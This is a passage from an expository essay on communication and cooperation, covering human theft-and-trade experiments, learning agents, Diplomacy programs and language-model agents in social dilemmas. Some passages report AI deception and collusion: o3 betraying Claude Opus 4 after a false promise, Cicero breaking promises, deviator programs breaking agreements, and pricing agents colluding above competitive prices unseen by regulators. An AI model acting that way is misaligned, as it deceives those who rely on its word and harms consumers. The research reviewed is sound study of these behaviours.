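| Without groups | 11.6%, 13.7%, 14.7%, 21.8%, 60.6%, 88.2% | 35.1% |

Smith and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two kinds of session, although they had expected the groups to keep the peace. Contrary to Nozick's theory, the players did not always end up in one group. In one session all six players joined the same group, but they kept robbing each other and the group later broke up.

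Smith and colleagues judged the effect of talk by comparing their six sessions without groups with eight that Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson had run earlier. The earlier game was very similar, but its players could not talk or give units away. Average efficiency did not differ detectably. The sessions with talk included both the best and the worst of the 14, and Smith and colleagues concluded that communication was not enough to solve the problem. But with so few sessions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

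The transcripts show how talk sometimes helped. In all four sessions that reached full cooperation, someone had proposed it in the chat room. In one session without groups, the first player to write pointed out that nobody was earning anything. Another suggested that everyone put their units into production, and a third added that if anyone got greedy, "everyone else will just steal from them". After one failed attack during the discussion, nobody attacked again.

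In the most efficient session, the players reached full cooperation less than a third of the way through. When one of them later stole a unit, the victim immediately took one back, and the stealing stopped. The players then argued about how to make up for earlier thefts, which was difficult because everyone had stolen from everyone. They agreed to return what they had taken and spent the rest of the session doing so.

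In a session with two rival groups, a player asked the other side to "take your units out of offense so i can trust you". The player had named an action that would count as proof, and the players could verify it because they could see each other's weapons. Both groups eventually put everything into production.

Talk may have served a different purpose in the sessions with groups. In all six sessions without groups, someone described the problem and suggested that everyone stop fighting, but this happened in only three of the six sessions with groups. Players also wrote "they" or "them" about ten times per session with groups and about twice per session without. Smith and colleagues suggest that forming groups made players think in terms of "us" and "them" and overlook what everyone could gain. That would limit any benefit from group identity, since people can identify with a faction instead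 of the whole community. The counts are weak evidence for this because they are not adjusted for how much the players wrote, and players who have rivals have more reason to mention them.

### A pact before the first theft

Ahn and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 580 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Groups of five played 24 periods together. In every period each player had ten new tokens to divide among four uses:

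- **Production:** the first token earned 15 points, and each further token earned less, down to 1 point for the tenth.
- **Theft:** each token took 10 points from a chosen victim unless the victim's protection stopped it.
- **Private protection:** each token lowered a thief's chance of success against its owner by 10 percentage points.
- **Collective protection:** each token lowered a thief's chance against every member by 6 points, up to a limit of 72.

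The third token put into production earns 11 points and the fourth earns 9. If nobody is protected, a selfish player therefore uses three tokens to produce and seven to steal. When everyone does this, each player produces 39 points, steals 70 and loses 70, and so ends with 39. If everyone used all ten tokens to produce, each would get 70.

Some groups could never talk. The others chatted in writing for four minutes before the first period and five more times during breaks in play, for 17 minutes in all. Players were anonymous and had different numbers in the chat room and the game, so nobody could connect a message with its writer's actions. In some of the groups that talked, players could also look up how much each member had stolen, while in others they could see only each member's total gains. The table gives the average number of tokens per player per period and the share of the possible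 increase from 39 to 70 points that players achieved.

| | No talk | Talk | Talk, thefts harder to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | 4.83 | 8.12 | 7.64 |
| **Theft** | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| **Private protection** | 2.74 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| **Collective protection** | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Share of possible gain** | 36.6% | 77.2% | 70.5% |

Theft fell by more than half with either kind of talk. None of the 37 silent groups put an average of eight or more tokens into production, but 25 of the 40 groups in the second column and 18 of the 39 in the third did. Even the silent groups stole much less than the seven tokens that theory predicts for selfish players.

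Groups that talked could have agreed to protect each other. If every member had put three tokens into collective protection, thefts would have succeeded only 28 per cent of the time. A token spent on theft would then have earned 2.8 points on average, less than the 4 points it would have earned as a seventh token in production. Each player would have earned 64 points without trusting the others to resist a profitable theft. Most groups instead agreed simply not to steal. A member of one American group wrote that "we don't need protection if nobody steals", and that group put every token into production from the fourth period until the last.

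Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the effect. Making thefts harder to trace had no statistically detectable effect, and groups whose members talked more about punishing thieves did no better. Groups stole less when more of their members agreed on a plan or mentioned trust. But people who already trusted each other may have been more likely to talk this way, so the talk itself may not have reduced theft.

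Ahn and colleagues compare groups that could talk with groups in an earlier experiment that could vote to make collective protection compulsory. Selfish players should have voted for compulsion, since it would have secured 81 per cent of the possible gain. Groups with the vote achieved only 48 per cent, far less than the groups that could talk but could not compel anyone.

Thieves could also use talk to deceive their groups. In one Mexican group, everyone agreed to put all their tokens into production, but one member stole in the first period. When the others complained, he pretended to be outraged too. He later urged them to rely on collective protection, but soon stopped contributing to it himself. He could do this because nobody could trace his messages to his thefts. Talk still seems to have helped the group a little, since it averaged 5.8 tokens in production, compared with 4.4 for silent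 groups in Mexico.

### Why the two experiments differed

Talk helped players far more reliably in Ahn and colleagues' study than in Smith and colleagues'. An effect as large as Ahn and colleagues found would have had a good chance of showing up even in 14 sessions, so differences between the games probably explain much of the difference in results.

Players in Ahn and colleagues' game talked before anyone could steal, whereas those in Smith and colleagues' game could fight from the start. In two of the latter game's sessions without groups, nobody wrote anything until the second half. In one session with groups, players began to discuss a truce just before time ran out. In another session, a player proposed cooperation early, but attacks continued to the end. Balliet found no statistically detectable difference between talking before repeated dilemmas and talking during them, but players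 in most such dilemmas probably could not be robbed while they communicated.

People who refused to agree did more damage in Smith and colleagues' game than in Ahn and colleagues'. In one of Smith's sessions, everyone wanted a truce except one player, who rarely wrote and ignored direct appeals. In another, two players would not agree, and one of them never sent a message. Ahn's groups also had uncooperative members, like the Mexican thief, but the rules limited the harm they could do. Suppose four members put everything into production without protection and the fifth steals with seven tokens. The thief takes 70 points, which is an average of 17.5 from each of the others and leaves them with an average of 52.5. That is more than the 39 they would each get if everyone behaved selfishly, and slightly more than the average in silent groups.

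In Smith and colleagues' game, thieves took the units that produced the victim's income, so every theft also reduced what the victim could earn later. An attacker could strike every 20 seconds, or 120 times in a session. Every attack on a player with no defences would succeed, so one attacker could take about 120 units if nobody fought back. The other five players together started with at most 125 units, so they could not safely disarm while even one player stayed armed.

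The fighting also continued while the players negotiated. Anyone who accepted a truce had to move units from weapons or defences into production, where others could steal them, and rearming took ten seconds. The first to disarm was therefore in the position of Hobbes's first performer. Ahn and colleagues stopped their game during the chat, and the players then made their decisions without seeing what the others had chosen to produce or steal. They still had to trust each other, but nobody had to disarm in view of armed opponents.

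All of these explanations are plausible given the transcripts, but the two games differed in too many ways to tell which mattered most. For example, Smith and colleagues' players also started with unequal holdings and argued about whether that was fair. Repeating their game with a four-minute pause at the start, and no other change, would show how much it matters that players can talk before fighting begins.

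### Trade among people who could steal

Bart Wilson and his colleagues have also studied whether people who can rob each other will trade. In these experiments players produce red and blue items and earn money for the items that end up in their houses. The instructions avoid morally loaded words such as "stealing", but players in the chat room use that word for what others do to them (*Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments*, *Economist Writing Every Day*, 2023).

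*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports an experiment in which players could gain by specialising in one good and exchanging it, but could also take each other's goods at no cost. In some sessions, players came to respect property without outside enforcement. This happened when they formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed their commitment through their actions. Giving players private means of protection tended to make the results worse. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude, like Hume, that property is a convention.

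These players could evidently talk, since they persuaded each other. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a public demonstration of the experiment with a live chat room projected on a screen, where students "bantered, cajoled and chastised each other into playing fair". Being able to talk was not enough to produce respect for property, which did not develop in every session. We cannot tell from the experiment whether talking was necessary.

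Players also had chat rooms in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2008). They lived in three separate villages and could obtain one good only from abroad. Players with a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to form the personal relationships they needed to specialise and trade over long distances. Smith and colleagues report that players wrote "we" much more often in their village chat rooms than in the room they shared with distant traders. People who can talk may therefore still fail to trade if they have learned from experience to expect theft.

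Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, found a form of exchange that looks less dependent on words. He first programmed software agents that returned favours and repeated whatever had raised their earnings. When the rules protected property, the agents behaved as people did, so he used them to predict what people would do without that protection. The prediction failed because, in five of six sessions, people adopted a convention the agents had not invented, "mutual taking", in which each side let the other take goods in exchange. This resembles Herodotus's silent trade, where each side left its property within the other's reach.

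Once Kimbrough made mutual taking available, the agents adopted it and again behaved as people did. Agents following simple rules could therefore maintain an arrangement they had not discovered, which fits the suggestion that cooperation may take more understanding to start than to continue. But Kimbrough does not say in his abstract whether the people could talk, so the five sessions cannot count as examples of people inventing trade without language.

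In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), players foraged separately, with good and bad luck at different times. They could give food to others, try to take it, or resist such attempts, at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking, but over time they shifted to giving food voluntarily and receiving some in return, although the instructions had not suggested it. The same caution applies here, because it is unclear from the abstract whether the players could discuss this change.

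Economists have also estimated how much a common language increases trade between countries. They usually predict trade from the countries' size and distance, then check whether pairs with the same official language trade more than predicted. In *Native Language, Spoken Language, Translation and Trade* (2014), Jacques Melitz and Farid Toubal improved on this by also estimating the chance that two people picked at random, one from each country, share a native language or can speak a common one. They found that the combined effect of all the linguistic influences was at least twice the estimate based on official language alone. Ease of communication mattered far more than shared ethnicity or trust, and translators and interpreters played a large part.

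These estimates support the claim that a common language makes trade easier, but cause and effect are hard to separate because trade also gives people a reason to learn each other's languages. Countries without a common language still trade, but their merchants, unlike agents in a state of nature, can hire interpreters and often have courts to enforce their contracts.

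## Learning agents and Diplomacy programs, 2016–2022

Nearly everyone in these experiments had been able to talk since childhood, so the results cannot show what agents without a language would do. Learning programs can start with no language. From about 2016, some researchers gave such programs a communication channel and studied how they used it, while others studied programs that could only observe each other's actions. The board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, became the main test for larger programs.

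### How programs learn a code

The programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought more reward than usual. A neural network takes the place of the urns described earlier, turning what the agent observes into a probability for each possible message and action. Unlike the urns, which changed only after a success, the network also makes an action less likely when it brings less reward than usual.

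Agents with a common goal have built codes in games where the speaker must describe an image to the listener. Getting started is the hard part, because agents that babble and ignore each other are already in an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing alone. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier by biasing speakers towards informative messages and listeners towards reacting to them.

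Agents can coordinate without agreeing on what their signals mean, and so without sharing a language. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate reliably, but about half the time they interpreted the signals differently, meaning that the sender, in the receiver's place, would have acted differently on its own message.

### Selfish agents with a free channel

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether selfish agents would build a code when they had to bargain. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each item was worth between 0 and 10 points to each agent, and neither knew the other's values. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's proposal. If they reached a limit of 4 to 10 turns without agreeing, both got nothing. Cao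 and colleagues made the limit random so that an agent couldn't wait until the last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

The agents had up to two channels. A proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals, which bound the proposer if the other agent accepted. A second channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols that committed neither agent to anything, so it was cheap talk. Without the proposal channel, an agent had to accept or refuse a division it could not see.

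Selfish agents learned to bargain when they could see each other's proposals. In one game, the agents had five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide. Each pepper was worth 8 points to either agent, each cherry was worth 7 to agent A and 3 to agent B, and the strawberry was worth 1 to A and 2 to B. B proposed a division that would have given A 30 points. A replied with one that would have given A 52 and B 21, and B then proposed one that would have given A 37 and B 35, a total of 72 points out of a possible 77.

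The symbols did not help the selfish agents, which got 77 per cent of the largest possible joint reward on average with neither channel and 75 per cent with the symbols alone. They mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly took turns taking everything. With both channels they got 87 per cent. Cao and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, each of which received the sum of the two rewards. These got 99 per cent with the symbols alone and 95 per cent with neither channel.

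Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language emerges only among cooperative agents. If so, agents would need shared goals before they could develop a language, which reverses the claim examined here. But their agents had no memory of earlier games, so lying in one game could not hurt them in the next, and Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated games would make the symbols more trustworthy. They also compared only completely selfish agents with prosocial agents, whose interests are identical. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts some communication between these extremes.

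*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues, studies communication between agents whose interests partly conflict. In its main game, a sender knows a target on a circle and a receiver picks a point. The receiver's own target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's, and each agent loses the distance between the chosen point and its own target. A receiver who knows nothing misses both targets by 90 degrees on average. If the sender reveals its target, the receiver can pick its own, and the sender loses only the angle between the two. A sender whose target is 30 degrees from the receiver's therefore loses 30 degrees if it is informative, compared with an average of 90 if it is not. At 180 degrees, every step towards one target leads away from the other, so the agents have nothing to gain from communicating.

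As this suggests, agents trained with standard learning algorithms communicated roughly in proportion to their shared interest. Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the bargaining game and could not reproduce Cao's results for the free channel. One of the agents did better without communication and learned to hide its proposals. When they changed the rule for ending the game so that both agents gained from communicating, selfish agents did so.

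The failure in Cao's experiment therefore came at least partly from that game's incentives. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that plain cheap talk also did little for self-interested agents in a 2019 study of social dilemmas played over many steps. Those agents did better when given an extra reward for influencing what others did, although such a reward changes their goals.

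### Messages that inform nobody

Agents may exchange orderly messages without communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the other agent does. Most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

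Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which their interests partly conflicted. When the payoffs stayed the same, the agents never learned to communicate, probably because each could adapt to what the other usually did. When the payoffs changed at random every round, an agent's message began to predict its next action. The table scores how much the message reveals about that action, with 0 meaning nothing. If all actions are equally likely, a message that always revealed the action would score 0.69 with two actions and 2.08 with eight.

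| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered in place of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were about as informative when the other agent never received them, so they cannot have become informative because they were useful. Lowe and colleagues trace this to the design of the network. The same layers produced both the message and the action, and they sorted situations by the action the agent was about to take, so even an untrained message output carried some information about that action. Changing the message had almost no effect on the listener in 89 per cent of games with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight. The listener could predict the sender's action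 about as well from the payoffs alone.

To find out whether a channel helped a group of programs cooperate, researchers have to alter or block the messages and see whether behaviour changes. A transcript in which every agent truthfully announces its next move does not show that the channel helped.

### A program that talks to people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, did not wait for programs to invent a language. They added ready-made English phrases to a program that plays repeated games. The original program, S++, came out best overall among 25 algorithms when playing against other programs, but did not reliably cooperate with people. The new version, S#, chooses among a set of simple strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts, in the following way:

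1. It estimates how much each expert could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its current aspiration.
2. It prefers, among the rest, experts whose plans fit what the partner last proposed.
3. It follows the chosen expert for several rounds and says things that match that expert's plan.
4. It adjusts its aspiration to what it has actually earned and starts again.

In the final experiment, 66 people played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, either with each other or with S#, without being told which. In some games, players could send messages chosen from the 19 kinds available to S#. Pairs of people and mixed pairs both cooperated about twice as often when they could send messages. Many people could not tell S# from a person, although it made more threats and gave less praise than people did.

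Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Some people broke their word, and many abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always left them worse off. S# usually did neither, because its messages came from the plan it was already following. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if the people had kept their promises and continued to cooperate, they would have done nearly as well as the pairs of S#.

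These games were repeated, so players could punish a liar. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes evidence of a "machine penalty" that is clearest in one-shot games without communication. In those games, people expect a program to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it. S#'s partners did not know whether they were playing a person or a program, so its results may overstate how well it would do with people who knew it was a program.

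### Learned barter

Trading agents can use fewer words than S#. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a simulated world where some were better at growing apples and others at growing bananas. Each agent got more reward from eating the fruit it was worse at growing. At the start, the agents did not know what their actions did, that the others were agents with aims of their own, or that trade was possible.

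The agents learned to produce, trade and eat apples and bananas, and their prices moved in the expected directions as supply and demand changed. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the system as letting each agent broadcast one of 19 offers to nearby agents. Agents asked for the terms that suited them best and lowered their demands when others did. When apples were plentiful on one side of the map and bananas on the other, some agents became merchants, buying each fruit where its price was low and selling it where its price was high.

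So agents can trade without conversation, but these agents did have a code of 19 offers, which people had designed and given fixed meanings. The world carried out each exchange as soon as an agent accepted an offer, so no agent could take the apples and keep the bananas. The exchange therefore needed no trust, like Hobbes's sale for ready money. Johanson and colleagues report that changes to the trading rules could help or hinder trade from emerging, which suggests that the designed offers and automatic exchange mattered.

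The 2023 study removed it. Its agents could only drop resources and pick up what others had dropped, like Herodotus's merchants. They still developed a form of exchange, helped by a campfire that kept them in one place long enough to try actions they would otherwise rarely have tried. They learned to avoid being cheated by their partners, but not always to stop a third agent from taking the goods. This is closer to trade without language than anything in the experiments with people, because the agents had never had a language. However, they could see each other's actions, and the designer had provided the campfire that brought them together.

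### Prices without messages

Cooperation among sellers can be bad for everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. Any seller could gain customers by undercutting the others, but all earned more if they all kept prices high.

The programs used Q-learning, which stores an estimate, *Q*, of how much each action is worth in each situation. After taking an action that brings a reward *r*, the program replaces the estimate with

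(1 − α)*Q* + α(*r* + γ*M*)

*M* is the program's estimate for the best action in the new situation, γ is the weight it puts on the future, and α is how fast it learns. A price cut that wins customers today therefore gets a low estimate if it regularly leads to situations in which the program earns little.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one program lowered its price, the others lowered theirs for a while, and then all of them gradually raised their prices again. This result held when costs, demand and the number of sellers changed. It resembles Axelrod's findings, except that people wrote the retaliating programs in his tournaments, while these programs learned to retaliate on their own.

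The sellers didn't need words, but they could see each other's past prices, and a price can serve as a signal, much as a shell fired at the usual hour did in the trenches. They also needed far more rounds with the same partners than most firms could devote to trial and error.

Language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had programs built on these models set prices. The programs quickly reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly changed the prices. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war.

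Like Schelling's students, these models had a common background to draw on, although they did not talk to each other. Their success is therefore little evidence of what agents without a language could do. Regulators would not have found this collusion by searching for messages between sellers.

### A Hobbesian learning model

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, used Q-learning in a game closer to Hobbes's than price competition is, since a seller that undercuts its rivals does not destroy their livelihoods. Four agents moved around a board of 16 squares and claimed each square they occupied. On its turn, an agent earned a point for every square it held. Invading another agent's land earned 10 extra points and cost the victim 25. If each agent holds four squares and none invades, each earns 4 points a turn. If each also invades once and is invaded once,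 each loses 11.

Ordinary learners went on invading each other, and their scores improved only sporadically. Long then introduced three mechanisms together:

- **Shared learning:** whenever one agent updated its estimates, every other agent made the same update as if it had been in that agent's position.
- **A binding vote:** if at least three of the four agents voted to defer to a sovereign, all four had to stay on their own land until the next vote.
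- **Rewards and penalties:** a successful vote brought every agent a bonus, while agents who voted to defer when the vote failed lost 10 points.

With these mechanisms, invasions fell to almost none. Long describes the shared learning as a channel that makes each agent's intentions accessible to the others. No agent chooses what to send through this channel, and none can lie. The agents could also see the whole board at all times. They therefore had more information about each other than speakers of a common language have, and were closer to Hume's mind-readers.

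The vote and the bonus probably explain much of the improvement. After a successful vote nobody could invade, so the agents mainly had to learn that voting for the sovereign paid. The ordinary learners could vote too and received the bonus, but did not learn from it. Long did not test the mechanisms separately, and the main comparison rests on three runs. The model therefore supports Hobbes's view that a common power can bring peace, without showing whether the agents had to know each other's minds to set one up. (Researchers have since put language-model agents in a similar state of nature.)

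### Alliances that need a contract

Long's sovereign protected everyone. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, showed that an alliance of some players against others is harder to learn. One of the paper's games has three players, each with chips of their own colour. A player can give a chip to someone else or throw it away. The player who ends up with the most chips from others wins a prize of 1, and tied players share it.

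Suppose three players each have one chip. If all three throw their chips away, they tie and each get 1/3 of the prize. If two players swap chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But a player who receives a chip and then throws its own away wins the whole prize. The two allies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and they can gain by cooperating only at the third player's expense.

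Agents that learned independently failed to form alliances. Hughes and colleagues then let each player propose a contract that specified a partner and what each would do. If two players proposed matching terms, the game enforced them. The agents learned to form alliances when they could make these contracts.

These contracts helped the agents find a partner and then bound them both, which are two of the jobs described at the start. A promise alone could only have helped them find a partner, because a selfish player who received a chip would still prefer a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 1/2. Alliances among learners of this kind therefore required enforcement as well as a code. In a longer game, players might be able to enforce agreements themselves.

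### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players represent the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which let them build armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. There are no dice. Each unit has a strength of 1, which it can add to another unit's attack or defence, even if that unit belongs to a different player.

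Players therefore need each other. If Russia attacks an Austrian army with two units, Russia wins by 2 to 1. If an Italian army supports the Austrian one, the strengths are equal and the attack fails. The players negotiate in private before each set of moves, but their promises are not binding, so Italy can promise to support Austria and then join Russia's attack instead.

In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages. They can still cooperate, because everyone sees the orders after each turn, and an order to support a neighbour's army is a fairly clear sign of goodwill. Philip Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network on human games of this kind in 2019. By 2021 SearchBot, a program from the company now named Meta, ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular website. Its successor, Diplodocus, played 200 games against 62 people in 2022. Both versions that took part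 had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games.

These programs show that a player can do well in such a setting without talking. They are weaker evidence about alliances, because the other players in their games couldn't talk either, and a strong player can win mainly through better tactics.

### Agreements and broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave programs a small formal language. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other that turn. In another, they could agree on particular moves. Programs that could make agreements beat otherwise similar programs that could not.

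At first the negotiators always kept their agreements. Kramár and colleagues then introduced programs that broke agreements when they could gain from it. The most damaging kind calculated its best moves assuming that its partner would keep the agreement. Like Robson's impostors, these deviators had a clear advantage among trusting negotiators.

Some negotiators responded by refusing to deal with a player who had broken an agreement. Others sanctioned the offender, changing their aims to actively reduce its chances for the rest of the game. Refusing to deal reduced the advantage of cheating, and sanctions reduced it much further. A deviator that learned to play against sanctioning programs kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim could do little about it.

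The agreements specified what each player would do, and the sanctions gave players a reason to do it. The players needed no outside enforcer, although people had programmed the sanctions. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that players who could choose whether to punish might leave it to others, because punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage, and that this could gradually erode cooperation. The sanctions also weakened as the game neared its end, as expected from the theory of repeated play.

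### Cicero

Meta's Cicero could negotiate with people in ordinary English, which Kramár's programs could not have done. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes the program. Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do. It then chose moves for itself and moves it wanted its partner to make, and a language model wrote messages to fit those plans. Filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

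Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. No silent version of Cicero took part, so the results do not show how much its messages contributed. Good tactics may explain much of its score, since Diplodocus had already played well against people in games without messages.

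In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, which took more than 200 hours of human playing time. They translated the messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was poor at persuading or deceiving them. The researchers concluded that it won through strategy more than through communication.

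Cicero's messages may still have been useful. A player who never answers looks suspicious in a game where everyone else is talking, and ordinary replies may have kept Cicero from becoming a target. But the study undermines the idea that Cicero achieved its high league ranking through its messages.

Cicero's developers had trained it to describe moves it intended at the time, but it could change its plans afterwards. Peter Park and colleagues later cited games in which it broke promises, and called this deception. Whether Cicero lied or changed its mind makes little difference to an ally who has just lost a supply centre. An honest statement of present intentions, like the soldiers' routine shelling, does little to predict the next attack.

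### Language models at the board

Cicero depended on a planner built for Diplomacy and on records of thousands of human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Alexander Duffy and colleagues presented software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. The larger models played best, but one with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could also complete a game.

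Duffy had already used such a system for a public series of games between well-known models, which he described in the newsletter *Every* in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 won most often, and deceived its allies to do so. In one game it persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to join its coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the contest's rules did not allow. It then betrayed Claude and won.

All these models understood each other's English well, and in that game their shared language made the false promise possible. But the series was short, the models differed in tactical skill as well as honesty, and nobody ran the same games without messages. The series shows that fluent agents can exploit each other's trust, but not how often talking helped them defend each other. Measuring that would require having the same models play the same positions with and without messages, a comparison also missing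 from Cicero's league.

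## Language-model agents with and without a channel, 2023–2026

Researchers have compared the same language models with and without messages, though in games much simpler than Diplomacy. Each agent reads a prompt with the rules, payoffs and history of play, then replies with an action. To add a channel, the experimenters ask each agent to write a message before it acts, and they copy that message into the other agents' prompts.

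Switching off the channel removes the messages but not what the agents already have in common. They learned English from overlapping collections of text, which include many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In many experiments, they are also copies of a single model. These agents have even more in common than Schelling's students did. If they cooperate without messages, they may be relying on expectations that they both picked up from language.

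### A simulated state of nature

In *Artificial Leviathan*, an early simulation based on Hobbes, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed nine agents in a world with little food. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and every day it could farm, trade or try to rob another agent. The agents differed in strength, aggressiveness and greed, and each remembered the last 30 actions it had taken part in.

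At first the agents robbed each other freely. Later they began to trade and to form alliances that they expected to protect them from robbery. In the end they gave up some of their freedom to a single agent, which became their sovereign, and the fighting gave way to peace.

Long's learning programs, described earlier, reached a similar peace through a vote that the game enforced. Dai and colleagues used agents that already knew a language, and their prompts told the agents to want peace and stability as well as survival and status. The model's training data probably also included many summaries of *Leviathan*, so it may have been continuing a familiar story. The researchers varied the agents' memory, their number and the wording of the prompts to test how robust the outcome was, but these tests do not isolate how much language contributed to it.

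### One word each

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a three-round stag hunt with and without a communication channel. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 each and the stag hunters got nothing. With the channel on, each agent first broadcast a single word.

Hunting stag is the better choice if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all do so. If they decide independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag, since 0.67³ is about 0.3. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to trick them into hunting stag. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues described earlier, which had the same feature, 90 per cent of human pairs cooperated when both players could speak. Theory and precedent both suggest that talk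 should work well here.

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, agents cooperated more often when they could send messages. Groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) never hunted stag without messages, but did so 96.7 per cent of the time with them. In groups made up of two pairs of agents, each pair from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. "Stag" made up 73 per cent of the words sent in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou do not state how many times they ran this game.

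The rate in the mixed groups was zero because every silent agent hunted hare every time, so they coordinated perfectly, but on the worse equilibrium. Their prompt may have contributed, because it called hare "the safe, low-risk outcome". Shared expectations can therefore prevent cooperation as well as support it.

Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family cooperated more without communication because similar training had led them to make similar choices. The payoffs are consistent with this explanation. Same-family groups without communication averaged 17.9 points over three rounds. If 52.2 per cent of their choices were stag, all members must have chosen stag together in about 45 per cent of rounds, so few stag choices failed. But the same-family and mixed groups also contained different models, and some models may simply choose stag more often than others.

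Another weakness of the comparison is that the message prompt asked each agent to write something that would help it "coordinate with others", while the silent agents received no such hint. Both prompts also named the game as a stag hunt, so a model could recall what it had read about the game. An experiment that gave the silent agents the same hint and left the game unnamed would better isolate the effect of the messages.

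Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a public goods game, in which players choose how much money to put into a common pot that is then multiplied and divided equally. When each token returned 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of what players had. When each token returned a whole token, contributions rose from 55 to 100 per cent, and a group of OpenAI models went from no cooperation to full cooperation. Players in that version lost nothing by giving, so they had no financial reason to hold back. Players could also pay to punish each other, and Madmoun and Lahlou report that messages lowered average earnings in the 0.4-token version because agents who announced good intentions were exploited and then drawn into punishment. That result is uncertain, since some of the reported earnings fit six rounds better than the stated ten.

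### Public and private messages

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of one model play 20 rounds of a public goods game, with each prompted to maximise its own earnings. In every round each agent received 20 tokens, and each token it gave returned 0.32 tokens to every member of the group. Each agent would earn 32 tokens a round if everyone gave everything, and 20 if nobody gave anything. But whatever the others did, each token an agent gave reduced its own earnings by 0.68 tokens.

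The agents could send no messages, one public message a round, one private message a round to a single partner, or both kinds. The researchers planned five runs of each condition. The table shows the average gift out of 20 tokens and, in brackets, the share of decisions in which an agent gave anything.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 (100%) | 16.6 (100%) | 20.0 (100%) | 19.9 (100%) |
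| GPT-4o | 9.95 (99.5%) | 10.0 (100%) | 12.4 (100%) | 10.0 (100%) |
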